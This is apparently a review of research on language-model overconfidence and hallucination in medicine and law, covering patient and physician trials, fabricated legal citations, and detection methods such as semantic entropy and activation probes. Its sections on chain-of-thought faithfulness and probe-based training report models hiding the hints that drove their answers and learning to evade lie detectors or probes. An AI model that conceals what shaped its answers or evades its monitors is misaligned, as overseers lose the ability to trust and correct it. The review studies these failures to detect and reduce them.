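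The incentive to guess seems to explain why models rarely say "I don't know" better than it explains their inflated confidence percentages. Accuracy scoring rewards giving an answer, but not claiming to be sure. The same guess gets the same mark whether the model states 30% or 98% confidence. The two problems can also occur separately. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on Tahermazandarani's ordinary questions but rarely chose the option to decline.

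*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes another explanation, that human raters prefer responses that agree with them and so may train models to please. Training choices must also matter, because developers face much the same leaderboards, yet their models range from underconfident to severely overconfident. Some leaderboards do measure calibration. Scale AI publishes a calibration error for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, although it ranks models by accuracy.

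### What exam questions leave out

Doctors treating patients don't get four answers to choose from. Byun and colleagues found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy on open-ended questions, where no answer choices narrow the possibilities. Calibration is also harder to measure on these questions, because many differently worded answers may be right and someone has to decide which ones to accept.

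An exam question also contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a doctor has to find out what is missing. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a study by Marc Succi and colleagues, who took 21 models through 29 clinical cases in stages. The models were generally good at the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis, which means keeping several plausible conditions in mind while information comes in. Asking for more information earns no marks on an exam, but models can do it when prompted. The same article reports that a framework by Maximin Lange and colleagues raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, though they have tested it only on written cases.

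Finally, exams count every error equally. Suppose a model gives a patient with chest pain a 90% chance of a strained muscle and a 1% chance of a heart attack. If missing a heart attack is 50 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, the doctor should order the test whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 2%. The decision depends on whether the 1% is accurate or should have been 5%. The ECE figures above compare accuracy with confidence in the answer the model chose, so a model could score perfectly on them and still get that 1% wrong.

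## Patients, doctors and lawyers who rely on model answers

A patient can get a correct answer from a model and still make a bad decision. She may not believe it, or the model may have listed the right diagnosis alongside two others. A doctor can also get a wrong answer, notice the mistake and treat the patient well. Researchers therefore need to measure answers and decisions separately. The best evidence on decisions comes from randomised trials, which pick at random who gets a model's help, or who gets deliberately bad advice, so other differences between the groups tend to even out.

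### Patients using chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read one or two of ten scenarios, each describing a patient's symptoms, habits and medical history. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants chose what to do on a five-step scale, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

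Each participant was randomly assigned to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the model users. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users, which implies that it named one in a little under half of its responses.

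The transcripts show where the information was lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from people giving the model incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 of the opening messages left out necessary information. In 7 of those 16 conversations, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the model considered. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to lie down in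 a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

A larger part of the loss came after the model had named the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People's final lists contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so people's own judgement added very little.

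The 94.9% is a generous benchmark, because the models received a text in which doctors had written down everything relevant, which real patients don't start with. The control group is a fairer comparison, and the models gave no benefit over it. But the trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing facts. The participants also had to imagine having the symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to read carefully.

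Testing the models on exam questions or with simulated patients would not have predicted these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on licensing exam questions about conditions for which people using the models scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and did poorly on different scenarios.

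### What people think a model knows

When asked to justify a choice, one participant in the Oxford trial said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Readers usually have to judge a model's confidence from its wording, since chatbots rarely display the probabilities behind an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information is lost in the wording. Its 301 participants in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

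The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they computed from token probabilities and did not show to participants. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.60, not far above chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap: people's estimates were further from the models' actual accuracy than the models' confidence was. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

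The design probably exaggerates the calibration gap. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Participants couldn't have known that the questions were unusually hard. The discrimination gap is more informative, because a uniform overestimate doesn't affect the AUROC.

In a further experiment, 179 participants read explanations of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation).

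Being more sceptical in general would not have helped these participants, because they lacked the knowledge to replace the answers they doubted with better ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

### Doctors given right and wrong advice

Doctors have relevant knowledge, but early results from giving them access to models were disappointing. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those using only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored higher than either group.

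A later trial in Pakistan had a very different result. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed up to six written cases in 75 minutes. Graders scored their lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who used a model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it.

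The paper concludes that doctors need education in AI, but the trial can't show that the training helped, because both groups had received it. It tests only the effect of giving trained physicians access to a model. The doctors' lower starting score may explain part of the contrast with Goh and colleagues' result, since doctors scoring 43% have more to gain than doctors scoring 74%. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, which fits this explanation.

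All of these results depend on how good the advice was. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

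Physicians offered error-free model recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with flaws in three of six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the whole effect came from the three flawed cases, the loss on those was about twice the average. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

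This is strong evidence that trained doctors can rely too much on a model, accepting bad advice they were free to ignore. It doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because no group worked without the model. Half of the cases contained an error, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If errors were rarer, doctors might be less watchful for them, as people in visual search tasks are when targets are rare.

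An older experiment with images suggests that experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists. The experiment did not involve a language model, and the initial run of correct suggestions may have made the effect larger than it would be with a system of mixed quality.

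### Better decisions and patient outcomes in Kenya

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks. Work in Kenya followed real patients. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, which uses a language model to check clinicians' notes. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest. She says she would normally have sent the baby home, but credits the tool with helping her. She referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

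In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), OpenAI and Penda, which both had an interest in a good result, reported that clinicians with an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Both figures are relative reductions in the errors that reviewing doctors found in the records.

The trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without an AI decision-support tool. They saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the 95% confidence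 interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no effect. The raw percentages point slightly the other way, which is another reason for caution. The researchers found no sign that the tool caused harm. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool improved clinicians' notes and recommendations.

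These results are consistent with each other. Only about 2% of patients in the control group had a treatment failure, so better decisions could prevent very few failures. If the tool prevented one failure in ten, reducing the rate from 2.0% to 1.8%, a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if each patient had a different clinician. The Kenyan trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one.

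### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers can check a model's answer more easily than doctors can, because they can look up whether a cited ruling exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers still filed a brief citing rulings that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a ruling was real, and ChatGPT had said yes. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the rulings, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

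Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. By the end of 2025 it contained more than 500 decisions from several countries, involving both lawyers and people who represented themselves. The count omits inventions that neither the court nor the other side noticed, and it can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI. The decisions show that people repeatedly skip a check that needs little expertise and takes a few minutes per citation. At two minutes each, checking 30 citations in a brief takes an hour, which can seem wasted to a lawyer whose last 20 briefs contained no errors.

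Specialised legal research tools retrieve real documents before they answer, which makes outright invention less likely. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main legal publishers. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, meaning that the answer was wrong or cited a source that did not support its claim. Some questions contained a false premise, so the rate in ordinary work could be lower. The publishers have also had time to improve the tools since the tests in 2024.

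Such errors are harder to catch than invented rulings because the cited case exists, and a lawyer has to read it to discover that it doesn't support the claim. The Stanford researchers tested the tools without lawyers, so their figures don't show how many of these errors would reach a court.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling readers how uncertain an answer is seems a natural way to correct misplaced trust. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by having models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence closely followed the wording. The researchers then simulated a model whose wording reflects its real confidence by keeping only the responses where the two matched. In this subset, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap narrowed.

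Participants could better recognise a doubtful answer, but they still didn't know the right one, so their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Outside an experiment, a person in that position could ask a professional, so the wording may be more useful than this result suggests. Nobody in the study used a system whose wording always matched its confidence, so the study does not show how people would respond to one over time.

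A long answer can also be reliable in one part and doubtful in another. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing people which parts are doubtful helps them. They recruited 275 graduates in the United States without medical jobs and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks, leaving 192 in four groups of 48. Everyone answered the same eight hard medical questions using prewritten answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong, and could open links or search the web. The first group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with a score for each reasoning step. The fourth saw the answer with its less probable words shaded in red.

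| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning step | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Final accuracy | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model significantly more often overall than people who saw no display, and the increase included wrong answers. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers but no better at rejecting the model's errors.

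The step-by-step diagram also reduced checking. Link clicks fell from an estimated 0.56 to 0.32 per question, and web searches from 0.34 to 0.25. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside sources, but then their judgement should have improved, and it didn't. Accuracy hardly fell when people checked less, so the checking may not have been very effective either.

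The displays differed in graphic design and in the source of their scores, as well as in level of detail. The scores for answers and steps were percentages the model generated as text, while the shading came from token probabilities. Shading can mark a word as improbable only because the model could have used a synonym. The researchers deliberately kept scores that were overconfident on wrong answers, since current models often produce them. The experiment is therefore a fair test of displays that developers could add now, but it does not show what accurate scores would do.

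Showing physicians how accurate a model is improved their diagnostic reasoning in one study. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

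The traffic light brought in outside information about which recommendations were wrong, unlike a model's confidence in its own answer, and that may be why it helped. But the researchers had planted the errors, and planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than natural ones, which those models might also make. The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show whether the traffic light would work alone.

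In the study of rare blood diseases, biased model responses sharply reduced the benefit physicians got from the model, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor further analysis by the model restored it.

Other remedies are still only proposals. Bean and colleagues recommend that chatbots learn to interview patients as doctors do and respond more consistently to similar descriptions, and that developers test them on varied real users before release. Maximin Lange and colleagues' framework for getting a model to ask clarifying questions might recover some of the facts that patients leave out. It would not help patients choose among the conditions a model suggests, which is where the Oxford trial's participants lost the most. In law, judges have responded with fines, but the number of cases and the number of lawyers using AI have both been growing, so the case count can't show whether fines deter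 anyone.

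## Detecting invented facts from a model's internal activations

Readers are poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and most displays that researchers have tested don't help. An automatic detector could help by flagging statements the model probably invented. The easiest place to look for a warning is the model's own explanation of its answer.

### What written reasoning leaves out

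Many models write out their reasoning along with an answer, and a doctor could check that reasoning for mistakes. The check is much less useful if the reasoning is unfaithful, meaning it omits what determined the answer. To test for this, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint such as "the correct answer is option B". If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

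In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 100 medical exam questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% of the questions right. When a hint named a wrong option, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. The review *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a similar test by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

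Ordinary medical prompts also contain hints, such as a patient's guess or the diagnosis in a referral letter. A doctor could read a plausible argument for the suggested diagnosis without learning that the model had just copied it from the prompt.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one example, a model argued that a coin could not cross a sea of mercury, then concluded that it could after a hint attributed to a professor. If the hint changed the written steps and those steps led to the answer, the steps helped produce it. This is a fair point about the definition of faithfulness, but the reader still can't learn from the steps why the argument changed.

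Afolabi and colleagues also deleted parts of each question that matched the model's stated reasoning steps, one at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the hint test, because a patient with five signs of appendicitis probably still has appendicitis when one is missing from the notes.

### Semantic entropy

Another approach ignores the explanation and asks the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, targeted confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that the model gives a different one each time. OATML (2024), their research group at Oxford, describes the method in a blog post of the same title:

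1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, using a language model to compare them.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. A simpler version just counts them.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share.

Suppose a model answers a question about a drug's maximum daily dose ten times. Six answers mean 20 mg, three mean 40 mg and one means 10 mg. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is H = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

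| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different doses | 2.30 |
| Six, three and one | 0.90 |
| All 20 mg, in ten different wordings, and right | 0 |
| All 20 mg, in ten different wordings, and wrong | 0 |

Without grouping by meaning, ten wordings of one dose would look like ten different answers. The grouping can also be wrong, as in a case OATML found where the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although the question asked which of them encephalitis inflames. The procedure takes roughly ten times as much computing as generating a single answer.

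The last row of the table shows the kind of error the method misses. Farquhar says in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that it won't catch consistent mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counting an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeated it. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores for self-consistent errors follow almost from the definition, but the paper also found that varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that trend continues, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of errors.

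*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as a readily usable safety gate for clinical work. It could reasonably block an answer that varies between samples, but agreement among samples shouldn't be enough to approve one.

### Probes that flag names, dates and citations

A probe can flag a doubtful statement without repeated sampling because it uses activations that the model already computes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and other entities while a model writes.

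The researchers first needed labelled examples, so they gave models thousands of prompts asking for detailed answers on subjects including medicine, law and history. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for them and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations, so a real but obscure reference could count as invented.

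The labels are decent but noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate test, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 81% of the errors, but it also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The probe takes each token's activation at a layer about 95% of the way through the model and computes the probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because averaging would dilute the signal when only some of them are wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong. A stronger version also trains a small set of extra weights inside the language model (a technique called LoRA) to make the activations easier for the probe to classify.

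The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench is a collection of medical questions that the researchers kept out of training.

| | Long factual answers | HealthBench | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with extra weights | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

On HealthBench, the stronger probe detected 71% of hallucinated entities and semantic entropy detected 26% when each wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities.

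Part of the gap may come from how the researchers adapted semantic entropy to long answers. They had the model continue ten times from just before each entity and measured how much the continuations varied. If a sentence could go on to name any of several real trials, the continuations will differ even though none is false. For trivia questions, which don't have this problem, semantic entropy nearly matched the plain probe on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B (0.91 against 0.92). The probe still takes far less compute, and its lead on long answers is large.

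Obeso and colleagues also asked the models whether their own sentences contained hallucinations. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models to answer this question barely helped. The activations therefore contained information about errors that was missing from the models' replies.

But many errors involve no invented entity. In one HealthBench answer, Llama-3.3-70B wrote that lithium is generally considered compatible with breastfeeding, which the researchers list among the answer's potentially life-threatening errors. Lithium is a real drug, but the claim about it is wrong. The labels sometimes cover whole phrases like this one, though the method mainly targets names, dates and citations.

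### Being unsure and being wrong

One reason a model's activations might reveal an invented fact seems to be that models represent whether they recognise a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about an entity such as an athlete or a film. Steering experiments showed that the model uses these features. Changing them altered whether the model refused to answer and disrupted the parts of the model that normally carry facts about the entity to the place where the answer begins.

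A model can recognise a name and still get a fact about it wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, who worked in Chicago for years but was born in Honolulu. Because texts about Obama often mention Chicago, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", through the same kind of recall that produces correct answers. If the question is about someone the model has hardly any information on, it has nothing to recall and produces a plausible city.

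The researchers separated these two kinds of error by giving two small open models about 12,000 short prompts and blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the answer. If blocking it changed the model's output a lot, they classed the error as associated with the name, and otherwise as unassociated. The best probe on LLaMA-3-8B distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. The sorting rule selects associated errors that resemble correct recall, which probably widens the gap. But associated errors and correct answers also looked alike in parts of the model that the rule did not involve.

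The probe is therefore better at detecting that a model is unsure than that a claim is false. A good overall AUROC can hide this weakness if most errors in the test are easy to detect. Associated errors made up only about 1% of answers about the least-known subjects, but 14% of answers about the best-known ones and nearly 30% of the errors in that group. A medical equivalent would be claiming that a common drug treats a condition it doesn't treat, when texts often mention the two together.

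Training models to refuse has the same problem. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on questions that led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that when a model has the relevant knowledge, its internal signal of truthfulness depends mostly on information flowing from the question to the answer. When the model lacks that knowledge, the signal comes from patterns in the answer it has just generated.

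### Training a model against its own warning signals

If a probe can detect inventions, a developer could also use it to train the model to make fewer of them. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), at Goodfire, did this with Gemma-3-12B. Their system works in a loop:

1. One probe finds checkable claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each is invented.
2. When the estimate is high, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim.
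3. Further probes score the retraction or correction, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model inventing fewer facts. Another 13 came from claims that the model fixed or retracted, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Most of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the probes running. The 10-point reduction looks like a real improvement, since the trained model made as many checkable claims per answer as before (about 63) and scored about the same on standard tests.

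A model trained to score well on a detector can do so by no longer inventing facts, but it can also change so that the detector no longer picks up the inventions. The second outcome would be worse than no training, because the developer would lose a working detector and believe that the problem had gone away.

According to *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector taught models either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on the setup. Gupta and Jenner found that models could learn to evade simple linear probes, while probes that use attention or take the highest score across a text kept working.

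Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent evasion by having the scoring probes read a frozen copy of the original model. Changes to the trained model's activations therefore don't directly affect its scores, and it could evade the probes only by writing text that produces misleading activations in the frozen copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro also found fewer hallucinations after training when it checked claims with web search, so the result doesn't rest on the probes' scores. But the same Gemini procedure had supplied the probes' training labels, so the model could have learned to exploit mistakes in that procedure. Training also lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers accept that further training might produce evasion. Their result shows that evasion is avoidable in one setup, but doesn't show that a developer can safely train against any probe.

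### New subjects, false alarms and closed models

A probe that works on one collection of questions may fail on another. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that general-purpose hallucination detectors did no better than chance on new datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that probes generally fail on new tasks, although those trained on one set of factual questions worked on similar sets. Other papers found smaller losses. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports average AUROC losses of 9% to 12% for three detectors, and in *HACK* (2025), probes for one type of hallucination lost less than 5% when only the prompt's style changed.

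Given these results, the HealthBench figures look good, but the training prompts included medical topics, so HealthBench was not an entirely new subject for the probe. The probes also did well on mathematics problems, which are much further from the training data (0.88 for the stronger probe). A hospital would still need its own test. For example, a discharge summary can be wrong because it contradicts the patient's record, and Obeso and colleagues did not train their probes to detect contradictions with a source document.

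False alarms are a problem even on familiar subjects. Suppose an answer contains 63 checkable claims, as Gemma's did on average, and a probe flags 70% of invented claims and 10% of true ones. If 13 claims are invented, it will flag about 9 of them and 5 true ones. If only 3 are invented, it will flag about 2 of them and 6 true ones, so three-quarters of the alarms are false. Checking those 8 claims is still much quicker than checking all 63, and an unflagged claim has less than a 2% chance of being invented, compared with about 5% for all the claims. But the probe misses 30% of invented claims, and readers may be less likely to check a claim that isn't flagged.

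A system can also use the probe to decide when to stop and decline to answer. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.3-70B on difficult factual questions, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 28% to 50%. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but right answers also fell, from about 212 to 96. The researchers call this trade-off impractical for users who expect help. It might suit a setting where a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer.

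Most patients and doctors can't run such a probe, because commercial chatbots don't show them the model's activations. They would have to rely on the developer to run one and report the result. Semantic entropy needs only several answers to the same question, so it works with closed models, but it misses errors the model makes consistently.

Someone without access to the model that wrote a text can feed the text to an open model and probe that model's activations instead. Obeso and colleagues found that, among five open models, this typically lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. But every probe did worse on text from larger models, possibly because those models state true facts that the reading model has never learned. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the method may do considerably worse on text from the best commercial systems.

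A second model helps detect self-consistent errors, the wrong answers a model repeats every time, because different models tend to make different ones. Llama-3.1-70B made self-consistent errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model to one on the model that wrote the answer, the AUROC for these errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

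## Looking inside models that read clinical notes and medical images

A model can predict a disease correctly by using a shortcut, a cue that has nothing to do with the patient. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the machine prints a mark in the corner of each image. Of 1,000 images, 200 have the mark, and 160 of those show pneumonia, compared with 80 of the 800 without it. A model that uses only the mark reaches an AUROC of 0.81 without any information about the lungs. At a second hospital, where no machine prints a mark, its AUROC is 0.5. A note template can have the same effect if intensive care uses one form and the outpatient clinic uses another.

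*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists documented shortcuts, including the hospital that took the X-ray, the maker of an MRI scanner, surgical ink in photographs of skin, and the letters that mark left and right. DeGrave and colleagues, cited in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), found that COVID-19 classifiers had learned traces of how each hospital acquired its images. Chest drains are another known shortcut. Doctors insert them to treat a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), so a model that relies on drains finds patients who are already being treated and misses those not yet diagnosed.

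Testing a model on more images from the same hospital won't expose a shortcut, such as reliance on a mark in the images, because the shortcut works there too. Inspecting the model's features might expose it, if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the model's activations has a feature that is active on the mark.

### Removing template features from a model of discharge notes

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, tried this on text. Their models read the discharge notes of intensive care patients and predict who will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The data are 49,832 notes from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, and about 1,830 of the notes belong to patients who died. The models are ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, two fairly small language models whose developers had trained them on clinical text. The method, called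 CAST, has four steps:

1. Train an SAE with 8,192 features on the model's activations for 200,000 notes.
2. For each feature, show a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) the ten passages where the feature is most active. Gemini describes the feature, assigns it a category and judges whether it relates to mortality.
3. Repeat the labelling three times, and mark a feature for suppression only if all three runs call it an artefact of formatting or anonymisation and unrelated to mortality. About half of the features that at least one run flagged as artefacts pass this test.
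4. Subtract the marked features from the activations, and fine-tune the later layers on the result.

The subtraction is

h̃ = h − Σ z_j d_j

where h is the activation, z_j is how active feature j is, d_j is its direction, and the sum covers only the marked features. Anything the SAE failed to capture stays in h̃. This protects clinical information that the dictionary missed, but it equally protects any shortcut that the dictionary missed.

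The marked features respond to line breaks, semicolons, tick boxes and the placeholders that replace names and dates in MIMIC. Notes in a working hospital contain real names and dates, so a model that relied on the placeholders would lose that signal when used there.

Mu and Chen compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning and with the simpler remedy of deleting the visible artefacts from the text before training. They also trained the models on MIMIC-IV and tested them on 42,548 older notes from MIMIC-III without further adjustment. The table gives AUROCs for one of the SAE designs, inserted at layer 8 or layer 11.

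| | ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | Longformer, layer 8 | Longformer, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.825 | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.867 |
| MIMIC-IV, artefacts deleted from text | 0.823 | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.857 |
| MIMIC-IV, CAST | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.852 | 0.874 |
| MIMIC-III, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.803 | 0.826 | 0.850 | 0.848 |
| MIMIC-III, CAST | 0.828 | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.853 |

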